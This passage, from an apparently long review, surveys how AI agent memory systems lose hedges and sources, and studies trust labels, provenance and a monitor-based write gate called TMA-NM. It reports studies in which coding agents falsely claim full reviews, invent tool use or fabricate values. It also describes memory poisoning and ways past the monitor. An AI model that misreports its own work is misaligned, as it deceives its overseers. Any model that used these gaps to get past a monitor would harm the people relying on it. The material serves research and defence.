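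Kwon's other tests included explicit hedges. For *FACTWASH* (2026), Kwon gave mem0 ten hedged remarks. It stored something for eight of them, and a checking program flagged five of those. mem0 turned "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg" into a promotion in late July or early August, a date it had invented. The program also wrongly flagged one of five well-sourced statements, so five in eight is only a rough figure. Zep, which stores memories as a graph of dated facts, did better with one kind of hedge. In a test with 12 invented people, it never turned "probably an admin" into a flat fact, but it did turn 11 of the 12 rumours and all 12 claims attributed to someone into flat facts. It also kept the original message.

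Kwon then put different versions of the false claim directly into the agents' instructions, without a memory product, to find out what the agents respond to.

| Wording of the claim that Alice is an admin | Requests wrongly granted |
|---|---|
| A bare statement | 81% by all five models |
| "According to the system of record" | 81% by all five |
| "A user states" | 47% by Haiku, 79–81% by the others |
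| "Reportedly" | 68% by Llama, 81% by the others |
| "Probably" | 0% by the two Claude models, 24–40% by the others |
| "Rumor has it" | 40% by GPT-4o mini, 0% by the others |
| Recorded but never verified | 0–1% by all five |

The mix of requests capped the figure at 81%, because models that acted on the claim granted every request allowed to an admin and refused those allowed only to an owner.

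Kwon concludes that agents obey confident wording, whatever the stated source. The "a user states" row supports this for four of the five models. The "system of record" row is weaker evidence, because the bare statement had already reached the ceiling, so a better source could not have raised the figure. Following a system of record is also reasonable when nothing suggests that the reference is forged. But the row does show that these agents could not recognise a false source in the text, so a write gate needs to get the source from somewhere else.

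The hedge "reportedly" had almost no effect. The uncertainty appeared in none of GPT-4o mini's or Llama's explanations for granting access. It appeared in 18 of Sonnet's 19 explanations, but Sonnet still granted access. Stronger models may make this error less often. GPT-5.4 wrongly granted 5% of requests across three hearsay phrasings, though GPT-5.4 mini still granted 41%. The result matters for medical records because clinical notes often rely on phrases like "patient reports".

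The effect also works in the other direction. When Alice was an admin but the memory stated without qualification that she was a viewer, all three models that Kwon tested denied every request she was entitled to make.

### Warnings, instructions and a second source

Marking doubtful memories as "unverified" reduced wrong grants, but only for some models. In the test with mem0, the agents wrongly granted 72% of requests without the tag and 28–52% with it, depending on the model. In another version of the access task, the tag reduced Sonnet's wrong grants from 77% to 18% but had no effect on GPT-4o mini or Qwen. With the tag, Haiku escalated 74% of the requests it should have decided itself when the memory was correct. A direct instruction not to trust the memory stopped all wrong grants in the access task, but only because the agents then escalated every request, even when the memory was correct.

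Adding a second source worked much better. Kwon told the agent that its memory might be unreliable and gave it an authoritative staff directory. Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Llama then decided every request correctly and escalated none. However, the directory was always right by design, and an agent that has such a directory hardly needs the memory. Many claims also have no comparable source to check against. For a penicillin allergy, the closest is a specialist's test, which most patients recorded as allergic have never had.

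Changing the instructions for consolidation also helped. Kwon told the writing model to keep any hedge or attribution and never to make a tentative claim sound more certain. For hedged rumours, this reduced wrong grants from 45% to 10% and raised escalations from 35% to 70%. The model still recorded firm statements as firm, and the agent still acted on them.

The format of a hedge affects whether it survives compression. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon wrote 60 claims in two ways, with the source and certainty either in brackets after the claim or in labelled fields such as "SOURCE" and "CERTAINTY". A model then compressed them to a very tight word limit. Haiku 4.5 kept the uncertainty in 30% of the labelled versions and 14% of the bracketed ones, while Sonnet 4.5 kept it in 56% and 41%. Labelled fields did badly when sources disagreed, because there was only one field for the source. This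 would be a problem for a disputed allergy that the patient reports but a clinic has ruled out.

A write gate could also compare each new entry with the message behind it and look for lost qualifications. In text that other researchers had annotated, Kwon's word lists found 94% of negations but only 66% of hedges and 49% of attributions. English has many more ways to express doubt than to say "not". Asked to make the comparison instead, Haiku 4.5 missed 14 of 20 misleading memories, often because it checked only whether they kept the main claim.

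### Facts that go out of date

A memory can mislead an agent even if everyone was honest and the original remark was true. Kwon wrote conversations in which Alice really had become an admin but later lost the role. When the conversation included the correction, mem0 and LangMem updated the memory, and Sonnet did not wrongly grant any of 16 requests. When the change happened outside the conversation, both products kept the old fact in all four conversations, and Sonnet wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem.

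Keeping the source would not solve this problem, because the source was right at the time. A date would help more. Mem0 stored an approximate date, so a program could request a new check after a few months. LangMem stored that the promotion happened "last week", which can't be matched to a date once the conversation is gone.

Verb forms also hold information about time. Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, compared statements such as "I am working at Corvida", which suggests that the job may be temporary, with "I work at Corvida". In 210 of 381 pairs, the writing model changed the first form to the second in its notes, and never the reverse. The effect on later decisions was less consistent. GLM-5.2 acted without asking the user on 64% of the "works" notes and 40% of the "is working" notes, but other models showed a smaller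 difference, no difference or the opposite.

### The same claim from different speakers

Kwon varied the wording of a false claim, whereas Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, kept the claim the same and varied who made it. Their benchmark, AuthMem-Bench, uses 50 customer-service conversations about airlines, shops and telecom companies. They inserted seven kinds of claim into each conversation to make 350 pairs of histories. In one pair, a user asks about a cancellation policy, and the two versions are identical except for the source of a claim about where the user lives. In the first, the user says their home city is Asterhaven, an invented place. In the second, the user mentions no city, but the policy search returns a third-party report that they live there.

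In a later task, the agent needs the detail to fill in a form or change a setting. It may use what the user stated, but it should ask before relying on the third-party report. If both conversations produce the memory "The user's home city is Asterhaven", the agent can't tell which source the memory came from. Zhan and colleagues count this as a false upgrade because the stored text implies more authority than its source had.

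They combined seven sets of memory-writing instructions with seven models: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They adapted five of the sets from mem0, LangMem, Graphiti and Letta, and wrote the other two themselves. False upgrades occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations. The exception was GPT-5.5 with an older set of mem0 instructions, which stored none of the 350 claims from someone other than the user.

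A combination counts towards the 48 even if it made only one false upgrade in 350 cases, so the rates are more informative than the count. They ranged from 2.6% to 44.3% in the 48 combinations, and the average for all 49 was 17.8%. Forgetting kept this average down, because the models left out 74.0% of the claims that the user had not made. They stored only 8.2% with the source intact, and about two-thirds of the claims they did store lost their source. Third-party reports about the user became plain facts most often, in 39.1% of cases, while options that a tool had offered became the user's own decisions in only 2.4%.

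Zhan and colleagues marked the important claim and told the models to store it, to distinguish forgetting the claim from losing its source. In a further test, they also told the models to preserve who had made the claim and whether the user had endorsed it.

| Instructions to the writing model | False upgrades | Claims by others stored | Claims by the user stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store whatever is useful | 21.6% | 25.3% | 58.0% |
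| Store the marked claim | 55.8% | 83.5% | 98.2% |
| Store the marked claim with its source and any endorsement | 9.9% | 82.5% | 98.6% |

Zhan and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is in the underlying model, but their results show that the instructions also matter a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average rate of false upgrades (30.4%) with the seven ordinary sets of instructions, but the lowest (0.6%) when told to keep the source. GPT-5.4 mini still made false upgrades in 29.7% of cases when given that same instruction.

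### Labels based on the speaker's role

Zhan and colleagues next gave the models ready-made memories and the later task. When the memories didn't name their source, the models carried out 50.3% of the unauthorised actions and 49.4% of the authorised ones, so the original source made almost no difference. When the memories did name it, the models still carried out 40.5% of the unauthorised actions. This result, from newer models, supports Kwon's finding about attribution.

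Separate trust labels worked far better. The benchmark has three labels: "authorized" for claims the user made or endorsed, "attested" for claims by the assistant, and "unendorsed" for claims from tools. The prompt explained what each label allowed. With correct labels, unauthorised actions fell to 5.8% and the models still completed 53.9% of the authorised ones, although no program enforced the labels.

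Kwon's "unverified" tag may have done worse because it came without a rule for using it. Kwon's stronger instruction included a rule, but it applied to every memory, so the agents had no reason to treat one differently from another. Zhan and colleagues got a similar result when they gave each memory the lowest label found anywhere in its conversation. The models then carried out 5.1% of the unauthorised actions and 5.1% of the authorised ones. An inheritance rule fails this way if it treats every message the model read as an input to every memory.

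Correct labels are not available in practice, so Zhan and colleagues built a system that assigns them automatically:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro consolidates the conversation into a list of memories.
2. Qwen3.7-Max reads the numbered conversation and, for each memory, picks the one message that most directly establishes it.
3. A fixed rule turns the role of that message's sender (user, assistant or tool) into a label.
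4. The system stores the label with the memory, and Gemini sees both when it carries out the later task.

This is safer than self-labelling because the writer does not certify its own claims and no model chooses a label. Self-labelling depends on how well a model can identify its own sources. But Qwen can still pick the wrong message. The resulting labels matched reference labels, which another model had helped produce in the same way, for 98.7% of 4,453 memories. However, about 80% of those memories came from the user. Of the 898 that did not, 26 (2.9%) were wrongly labelled "authorized".

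The agent took the unauthorised action in 59 of 350 cases (16.9%) without labels and in none with automatic labels. In the 70 cases that Zhan and colleagues had set aside for the final test, the number fell from ten to zero. All 350 cases come from only 50 conversations, so the true rate with automatic labels could plausibly be as high as 7.1%.

The labels barely changed task success, which was 39.7% without them and 40.0% with them, but both figures are low. Gemini failed to store 94 of the 350 facts that the user stated. With labels, it completed only 140 of the 256 tasks whose facts it had stored, so more failures happened after storage (116) than during it (94). The scoring was strict, since the agent had one attempt and had to choose the right tool and get every value right.

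Low task success also limits what the 0% can show, because an agent that often fails to complete tasks will also fail to misuse many of the claims in its memory. Gemini stored only 139 of the 350 claims from other sources and misused 59 of them without labels, so the labels could prevent only those 59 errors. An agent that remembered more and completed more tasks would be a harder test of the labels. Results also vary by model. GPT-5.4 mini carried out 33.1% of the unauthorised actions even with correct labels on the same kind of plain text.

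### From test conversations to real records

The two studies have different strengths as evidence about real systems.

| | *Manufactured Confidence* | AuthMem-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Models that made the decisions | Five in the main tests, three of them from 2024 | Seven, all from 2026 |
| How memories were written | By mem0 and LangMem themselves | By models following adapted or new instructions |
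| Conversations | Short invented messages and sessions | 50 customer-service histories with inserted claims |
| What varied | The wording of a false claim | Who made the claim |
| What counted as an error | Access beyond the person's clearance | An action the user had not authorised |

Kwon tested the actual products, but on only a handful of sentences. Zhan and colleagues covered far more cases and newer models, but a finished product may do more than follow its writing instructions, such as merging new memories with old ones. Both studies used claims chosen to expose the problem, so their results can't show how often it occurs in ordinary use.

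The best evidence on real text is a small test in *FACTWASH*. Kwon had a model extract memories from business emails sent at the energy company Enron, then judged a sample without knowing what the checking program had decided. Of 29 misleading memories, only two had lost a hedge or a limit on the claim. The other 27 were wrong, invented or inferred. For example, someone asked Lynn and Steve in one email whether logistics could build a report, and the model stored "Lynn works with Steve in logistics". In conversations written to contain hearsay, 11 of 20 misleading memories were misleading because they had lost a hedge or limit. Kwon was the only judge and agreed with their own earlier labels just 70% of the time, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Still, judging by the emails, plain errors may be a bigger problem than lost hedges in some records.

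The rule in AuthMem-Bench would also need to change for a hospital. It gives the highest label to the user and the lowest to tools, which makes sense for a home city or a seat preference. For a penicillin allergy, it would rank the patient's recollection above an allergy clinic's report retrieved with a tool, because the labels reflect what the user has authorised rather than what is true. Zhan and colleagues let each deployment choose its own mapping from sources to labels and allow separate labels for trusted tools, but they tested only the simple version.

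That version also depends on knowing who sent each message. A chat system records this automatically, but an AI scribe has to work it out from a recording and sometimes attributes one person's history to another. A single message is also often not enough to support a memory. When *Memory Is a Derivation* examined 400 memories, the passages the writer cited were insufficient for 42.5% of them in one collection and 51.0% in the other. Searching the earlier conversation found enough support for about 60% of the memories with insufficient citations. If a patient mentions a rash and a tool result names the drug, the combined claim has two sources, and a label taken from the patient's message alone would be too high under the benchmark's rule.

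A label stored outside the text is safe from rewording, but ordinary software can still lose it. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a memory product, altk-evolve, whose consolidation step rebuilt the information attached to each merged entry from a fixed list of fields. It silently dropped everything else, including a tag that another team relied on to show how the entry had been generated. The code that counted supporting evidence was also wrong at first, because it counted the same item twice whenever the model repeated its number. The developers now have an automatic test that fails if support disappears during consolidation, and the software copies any lesson the model leaves out, word for word, into the new memory.

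## Tests of whether language models know where a claim came from

Self-labelling would be simpler than having a second model trace each memory to a message, as AuthMem-Bench's automatic labels do, but it requires a model to answer four different questions correctly about its own claims. For the entry "allergic to penicillin", they are:

- Did the patient say it, or did the agent suggest it earlier?
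- Did the agent read it in this patient's file, or recall something from training?
- Did a source state it, or did the agent infer it?
- Did the agent open the clinic's report, or does it only say so?

Researchers have mostly studied these abilities separately, and there is far more evidence on some than on others.

### Source monitoring in people

Psychologists call the human version of this ability source monitoring. In an influential 1993 account, Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay proposed that people work out where a memory came from by its qualities. Memories of real events tend to have more sensory detail and context, such as a voice or a place, while imagined ones tend to have more traces of the thinking that produced them.

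*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) summarises experiments in which people see some word pairs in full and complete others themselves. People later identify the source of a word much better than chance but far from perfectly, and they often remember a word they supplied as one they had seen. When judging words they supplied, they are equally confident whether or not they are right.

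A language model has an advantage over people in identifying where a claim came from. As long as the conversation is still in its input, it can look back at the words and at the markers that show who wrote them.

### The model's words or someone else's

Ranjan and colleagues adapted the word-pair test for six open models: four versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 70B and a Llama 4 model. A model either received a full pair and copied its second word, or received one word and added a second. It then stated whether the second word came from outside or from itself, and rated its confidence from 1 to 6. In one experiment, these questions came right after each pair. In the other, the model worked through 10 or 20 pairs before the first question about sources, and in half of the runs it received feedback on its answers.

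| When the question came | Correct on the model's own words | Correct on supplied words |
|---|---|---|
| Directly after each pair | 100% | 48–100%, depending on the model and set-up |
| After all the pairs, no feedback | 38% | 76% |
| After all the pairs, with feedback | 57% | 57% |

The 100% score is less impressive than it looks, because the models tended to claim words as their own, and a model that always did so would also score 100%. Many of the errors on supplied words began when a model wrote a different word from the one it was given to copy. If it then claimed the word it had written as its own, it was arguably right.

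After the delay, the models leaned the other way, toward attributing their own words to the outside source. Without feedback, their accuracy averaged about 57% across both kinds of word, where guessing would give 50%. Most could hardly tell the sources apart, and only Llama 3.3 distinguished them well. One version of Gemma attributed all of its own words to the outside source in 376 of 400 runs. This bias is the more dangerous one for a medical record, because an agent that mistakes its own earlier guess for the patient's words would label it as transcribed speech.

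After the delay, the models were on average no more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, and confidence ratings depended mainly on which model gave them. With feedback and the shorter list, Llama 3.3 became slightly better at telling the sources apart, but it now tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. The smallest Gemma model began to swap the two sources systematically. These ratings would therefore be of little use in a write gate that accepted labels above a certain confidence.

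The delayed results may understate what the models can do. Ranjan and colleagues ran the models with the software's default limit on conversation length. If the longer conversations exceeded that limit, the models were guessing about words that were no longer in their input. The models are also much less capable than the best current ones.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested more capable models on a related task. They inserted text into the model's side of a conversation and asked the model whether it had written that text. In the main test, Claude Opus 4.5 never denied writing its own text, but it missed most of the insertions. Its accuracy, averaged over inserted and genuine text, was 55–68%, where chance is 50%. Prompts that explained the task more fully raised its detection rate considerably.

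The models seemed to rely on clues such as writing style and stray formatting. Some, including GPT-5.2, were also more likely to claim programming work as their own if it had succeeded. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study with a similar result, in which models asked to pick out their own answers chose whichever answer they judged best. This bias would be a problem in a shared record, because an agent would tend to disown its entries that turned out to be wrong.

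Models may have better information about authorship than their answers reveal. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports that each of five models was more certain of the next word when processing its own answers than when processing the other models' answers. But when Llama 3.1 70B had to state whether someone else had begun its answer, it made a fresh judgement using a separate mechanism, which compared the topic it had planned with the topic of the text. Replacing the stored plan could make the model deny writing an answer it had written freely.

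The model's own judgement of where a claim came from matters only once the chat software's record of who sent each message is gone, for instance after consolidation. The delayed test suggests that this is also when the model's judgement is least reliable.

### Reading or recalling

*The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a model could write the same sentence with or without reading a document, inspecting the sentence can't reveal whether it read the document. This can happen when a patient's file contains a guideline on penicillin allergy that the model also saw in training.

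Yu and colleagues had nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen each continue Wikipedia passages twice, once with the passage in the input and once without it. They measured how far, and in which direction, the passage shifted the model's internal state at various depths. A simple classifier then used these shifts to predict whether the model had probably seen the passage in training.

The classifier scored between 0.71 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Methods based on the probability the model assigned to the text scored at most 0.60. Adding measures of the model's output to the internal measures made almost no difference, so nearly all of the useful signal was internal. Most of this signal remained when the seen and unseen passages had similar topics.

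Yu and colleagues stress that this does not show which source the model used for any particular sentence. A model that saw a passage in training might recall it, or might still read it from the input. A model with no detectable difference isn't necessarily safe, since it may recall text in ways the method misses.

The test passages counted as seen come from before March 2017, and those counted as unseen come from after February 2018, so the classifier may partly have separated old articles from newer ones. The models date from 2024, so many of them had probably seen the later passages too. On another set of Wikipedia texts, the classifier did no better than chance, which Yu and colleagues attribute to how that set was put together.

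### Citations added to fit the answer

Many systems prompt the model to cite the document each statement came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped produce the statement. A model can answer from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cite a document that happens to agree.

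Their experiment used Command R+, a model trained to give cited answers. They took short phrases for which it had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", and added them without context to other documents. When they added a phrase to a random document, the model cited that document for the phrase in 12% of cases. The model did so in 57% of cases when the document was one it had judged relevant but not cited. This is good evidence that the model chose citations partly by matching words, but it doesn't show that the answers themselves came from memory.

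In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested this more directly. They chose answers containing a number, usually a year, that also appeared in the retrieved passages. They then replaced the number throughout the passages and asked the question again. A model that still gave the old number had presumably recalled it.

Across six open models with up to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers with a clear result came from memory. In the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest. The rate also depended on how implausible the new number was. For one mid-sized model, it was 4.6% when the year changed by two to five years and 16.3% when the year changed by more than a century.

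The four larger models gave a citation for 89–100% of their answers from memory, about the same share as for answers from the passages. Abbas and colleagues then ran the usual kind of automatic check, a model trained to judge whether one text supports another, and it did no better than chance at finding the answers from memory. For one model, searching the cited passage for the number in the answer would have caught all 35 cited answers from memory, because the number was never there. The same search would have wrongly flagged only 3.5% of the cited answers that did come from the passages.

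That search works only when the model's memory and the document disagree, but those cases matter more for a record. If the document does contain the stated dose, the entry matches the document even if the model took the dose from memory. It is more dangerous for an agent to replace an unusual dose in the patient's file with the usual one.

Abbas and colleagues also compared the probability the model assigned to the number with and without the passages. This separated the two kinds of answer better than the support check did, but mainly because it measured what the model had already learned. One model could produce the number without any passages in 220 cases, but in 191 of them it still followed the altered passages. Flags based on the comparison would have been wrong more often than right. The method also needs probabilities that the leading closed models do not provide.

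In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model gave the altered number but also mentioned the one it remembered and warned that the source looked wrong. These answers are more useful because a gate could send such an entry to a person along with both numbers.

### Influences that an answer leaves out

A model may also use something in its input without mentioning it. To test this, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a note suggesting a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and its explanation should mention the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) reported that models often left such hints out of their written reasoning.

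More recent work compares that reasoning with the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced an open reasoning model. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not. Both mentioned it in 32.4% and neither did in 11.8%. Models differ widely. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B mentioned hints in 93% of its reasoning texts and none of its answers, while Qwen3.5-27B mentioned them in 99% of its reasoning texts and 80% of its answers. Both studies searched for keywords, so a passing reference to the hint could count as disclosure.

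Models disclose more when asked. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models mentioned a hint in the text unprompted in 20.7% of 1,908 trials, but they mentioned it in every trial where they were explicitly instructed to. When asked afterwards, they confirmed having seen it in 99.4% of trials. This was easy to confirm because the hint was in the text, and it does not mean that the hint affected the answer. Similarly, an agent that has to fill in a source field will probably list the documents it received, but the list may not show which ones it relied on.

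### Stated or inferred

There is much less evidence on whether models can distinguish what a source stated from what they concluded themselves, and the closest comes from programming. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 339 claims from real sessions in which a user challenged an agent's report and the agent admitted the claim was wrong or unsupported. In 25 of them (7.4%), the agent had presented a possible cause as an established one.

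In one of these cases, a user's program played no sound. The agent delegated an assessment, which suggested that one component might not be receiving any audio. In its final report, the agent stated as fact that this component produced a stream without audio, although no test had isolated it as the cause. The scribes similarly tended to write possible diagnoses as definite ones, but here the uncertainty was lost between two programs rather than between a speaker and a program.

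Only three of the 339 claims named the wrong source for a piece of information. Such errors may be more common than this count suggests, because users are more likely to object to a failing program than to a wrong attribution.

The boundary between an inference and what a source states can be unclear. In another session, an agent reported that an installation command had created a file. The log showed that the file did not exist beforehand and that the command succeeded, but nobody had checked for the file afterwards. Yang and colleagues accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file. Their automatic detector rejected it for lack of an observation. Both positions are reasonable, so a hospital that wants to label inferences would have to define how obvious a conclusion must be to count as something the source stated.

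### Checks that never happened

The strongest evidence is on false claims of checking, and it covers models from 2026. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as a software team's backlog or the code of a payments service. Each set was small enough for the model to read at once. The researchers compared the final report with a log of the files the agent had opened, counting a file as opened if the model had received even one line unique to it.

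The agent left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, and the report was misleading in 80.4% of those runs. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Runs with every file opened | Incomplete runs: gap admitted | Incomplete runs: gap not mentioned | Incomplete runs: full review claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
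| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two of five tasks) | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents led them to open more files. But when a review was still incomplete, 83–100% of the reports were misleading, depending on the model.

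The rates should not be applied to agents' work in general. The study used only five tasks, which the researchers made demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have put Anthropic's models at a disadvantage. Still, nobody told the agents to hide anything, and the prompt asked them to report how they had chosen what to review.

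Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look successful. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3. It responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were misleading.

False reports are common in ordinary work too. Yang and colleagues separately sampled 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Sometimes the agent had checked the wrong thing. One agent reported that a new version of a website was "deployed and healthy" after a health check that had tested the old version. A "verified" label in a medical record could be wrong in the same way if the agent had opened a report about another patient or an earlier test, so the label needs to identify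 the exact document and version.

The software around the model can also cause false claims. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined failed runs by 13 models and found invented tool use in 0–42.5% of each model's failed runs. In nearly all the commercial models' failed runs where no tool was called, the model had written its tool request and a final answer in the same response. The software accepted the answer and stopped before running the tool. One of the models called tools in 61% of runs with this software and 93.5% with a different interface.

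A tool can also run and return nothing usable. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), models that needed an exact value from a tool sometimes made one up when this happened. The instructions that prevented this gave the model something else to report instead of an answer. A source field should therefore include an option such as "could not open the report", so that the agent has a true label to choose.

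Admissions of failure are more trustworthy than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which agents build or improve other agents, compared final reports with logs of the work. The logs contradicted none of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion. They contradicted nine other reports, all of which claimed the work was complete. In one of these, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output, although it had never run that version. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a gate could let a model lower the trust label on its own claim without evidence, while requiring evidence to raise it.

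Logs can supply evidence of where a claim came from. Yang and colleagues built a detector that gives GPT-6 Astra an agent's report, the agent's log and a list of typical errors. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found 60% of the unfaithful claims when given the log and only a one-line question. A program can check the log for whether an agent opened a document, without using a model. Epistemic Guard's signed tool receipts make such a record hard to forge.

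### An experiment on the three labels

None of these studies had a model label its own claims as transcribed, inferred or verified. An experiment could do this with invented patients, whose details no model can have seen in training. Each patient's file would lead the model to write the same entry, "allergic to penicillin", in one of four ways.

| What the agent receives | Correct label |
|---|---|
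| A visit transcript in which the patient states the allergy | Transcribed |
| Old prescriptions that avoid penicillin, with no stated reason | Inferred |
| A clinic's report that states the allergy and opens normally | Verified |
| The same prescriptions, and a clinic's report that fails to open | Inferred |

The entry's wording is always the same, so the model could not guess the label from it. The last route would show whether the model claims to have read a report it only saw listed. "Verified" would mean only that the agent had opened a report from the clinic, and a program would have to confirm that the report was authentic.

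The researchers should ask for the label three times: immediately, after the agent has written entries for 20 other patients, and after consolidation. They could test whether the agent used the report or merely had it available by changing a detail in the report, such as the test date, and checking whether the entry changed too. They could also compare the agent's labels with those assigned by a program from the transcript and the tool log.

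Overall accuracy would be a poor measure of success because some errors are more serious than others. Labelling a verified result as inferred would take up a few minutes of a clinician's time, but labelling an inference as verified could let it enter the chart without review. The experiment would need many inferred claims to measure how often the second error occurs. Even if a model labelled 300 of them without calling any of them verified, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%.

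## TMA-NM, a design that fixes trust by the channel of arrival

If a model cannot reliably identify where its claims came from, the software around it can track this instead. Louck proposed TMA-NM (Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable) in June 2026 for the long-term memory of a single agent. It uses a monitor, a program outside the model that oversees everything the agent stores, retrieves and does. The monitor labels each item by the channel it arrived through, regardless of its wording. "Non-malleable" means that rewording or copying an item cannot raise its trust label.

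### From channel to permitted use

The monitor recognises four origins and gives each a fixed limit.

| Channel | Permitted use | Allergy example |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own prompt | Act | A clinician types that the patient is allergic to penicillin |
| An authenticated tool on an approved list | Act | The allergy clinic's system returns a positive test |
| The agent's own notes | Inform | The agent infers an allergy from old prescriptions |
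| Anything else, such as web pages and other people's messages | None | The patient mentions an allergy in a recorded visit |

An item marked "act" can supply the key value in a consequential action, such as the payee of a payment. An item marked "inform" can only contribute to the agent's answers. An item marked "none" stays in memory, and the agent may mention it along with its source, but it cannot justify a consequential action on its own.

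Louck does not discuss recorded speech, so the last row is an interpretation. The agent works for the clinician, so the patient is a third party whose words reach the agent. If a hospital put its transcription service on the approved list instead, every sentence in every transcript could justify an action.

Derived items follow the inheritance rule, which applies Biba's minimum to single items. If the agent combines the patient's remark and the clinic's report in one note, the note gets the label "none". The rule also covers tools. Because the monitor cannot track what happens inside a tool, it gives the output the lowest label among the inputs the agent passed in.

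When the agent proposes a consequential action, the monitor finds the value that matters and works through four steps:

1. If no untrusted item in memory points to this value, allow the action.
2. If at least two independent trusted parties support the value, promote the untrusted items and allow the action.
3. If the user has approved this exact action, use up the approval and allow the action.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

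Two parties count as independent if they have separate cryptographic identities, belong to different organisations and do not draw on the same data. A user's approval covers one tool, one value and one amount, and it works once. If the agent changes the payee afterwards, the approval is void. In a hospital, the approval would also have to specify the patient's identity. Approval does not change the stored claim's label, so the agent needs a new approval the next time it acts on that claim.

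The monitor logs every write, promotion and decision. Each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so altering an old entry breaks the chain of hashes. The log doesn't block anything, but it can help investigators notice when a channel suddenly delivers far more trusted items than usual.

### The allergy entry at the gate

Suppose the patient mentions the allergy in a recorded visit and the agent stores "allergic to penicillin" in its memory. The note inherits the label "none". The agent then tries to enter a confirmed allergy in the chart. The chart is outside the agent's memory, so this write is an action, and the monitor, serving as the chart's write gate, blocks it until a clinician approves it. If the agent had only the clinic's positive report, the entry would pass at step 1.

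Read literally, the published steps have two odd consequences. The first arises when the agent retrieves both the patient's remark and the clinic's report. Step 1 no longer applies, because the remark is an untrusted item that points to penicillin. Step 2 requires two trusted parties and the clinic is only one, so the clinician has to approve an entry that would have passed if the patient had said nothing. Step 2 requires the second party to limit the damage from a compromised tool, but a value supplied by a compromised tool alone still passes at step 1.

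The other consequence is more serious. The table limits the agent's own notes to "inform", but step 1 checks only for untrusted items. If the old prescriptions came from a trusted tool, step 1 allows the inference drawn from them because it has no untrusted source. An allergy that the model invented would also pass. For a shared record, the table's limit is the safer rule. Louck's benchmark would not expose the conflict, because its attacks all begin with untrusted content.

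### Summaries, echoes and repetition

Louck designed TMA-NM to defend against attackers who get an agent to store a claim and later act on it. The link between such a claim and its untrusted origin can be lost in three ways, all of which can also happen by accident.

The first is a summary, where an agent reads a web page and saves the main point in its own words. The note reads like the agent's own observation, and the link to the page may be gone. Under TMA-NM, the note keeps the page's label even if the new wording looks harmless.

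The second is a trusted tool repeating its input. For example, the agent might pass the patient's remark to a drug-checking program, whose reply repeats the allergy. A system that trusted everything from that program would trust the remark. TMA-NM gives the reply the remark's label, because the remark was one of the inputs.

This rule covers only what the agent passes to the tool in that call. If another agent copied the remark into the chart last year, today's agent can retrieve it by entering the patient's number. The number is trusted and the chart is on the approved list, so the old remark comes back marked "act". Louck names a fully compromised tool as the main remaining risk, but a chart can contain errors without being compromised. Most penicillin allergy entries are wrong, and a hospital that put its allergy list on the approved list would give them the highest label.

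The third way is repetition, where several untrusted items make the same claim and look like a consensus. Step 2 ignores them because it counts only trusted parties. The monitor also rejects a value if its two supporting parties belong to the same organisation. In Louck's stress test, two compromised parties in one organisation got their value past a simple count in 67% of trials but never past the monitor. Two compromised parties in separate organisations got past the monitor in 67% of trials, and requiring three supporting parties stopped them.

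Medical records are a hard case for this check because two separately managed hospitals may have copied the same unverified account. Their entries would not be independent under Louck's definition, but the monitor compares organisations and would need the full lineage of both entries to detect the shared source.

### Three theorems and a small model

Louck states three theorems:

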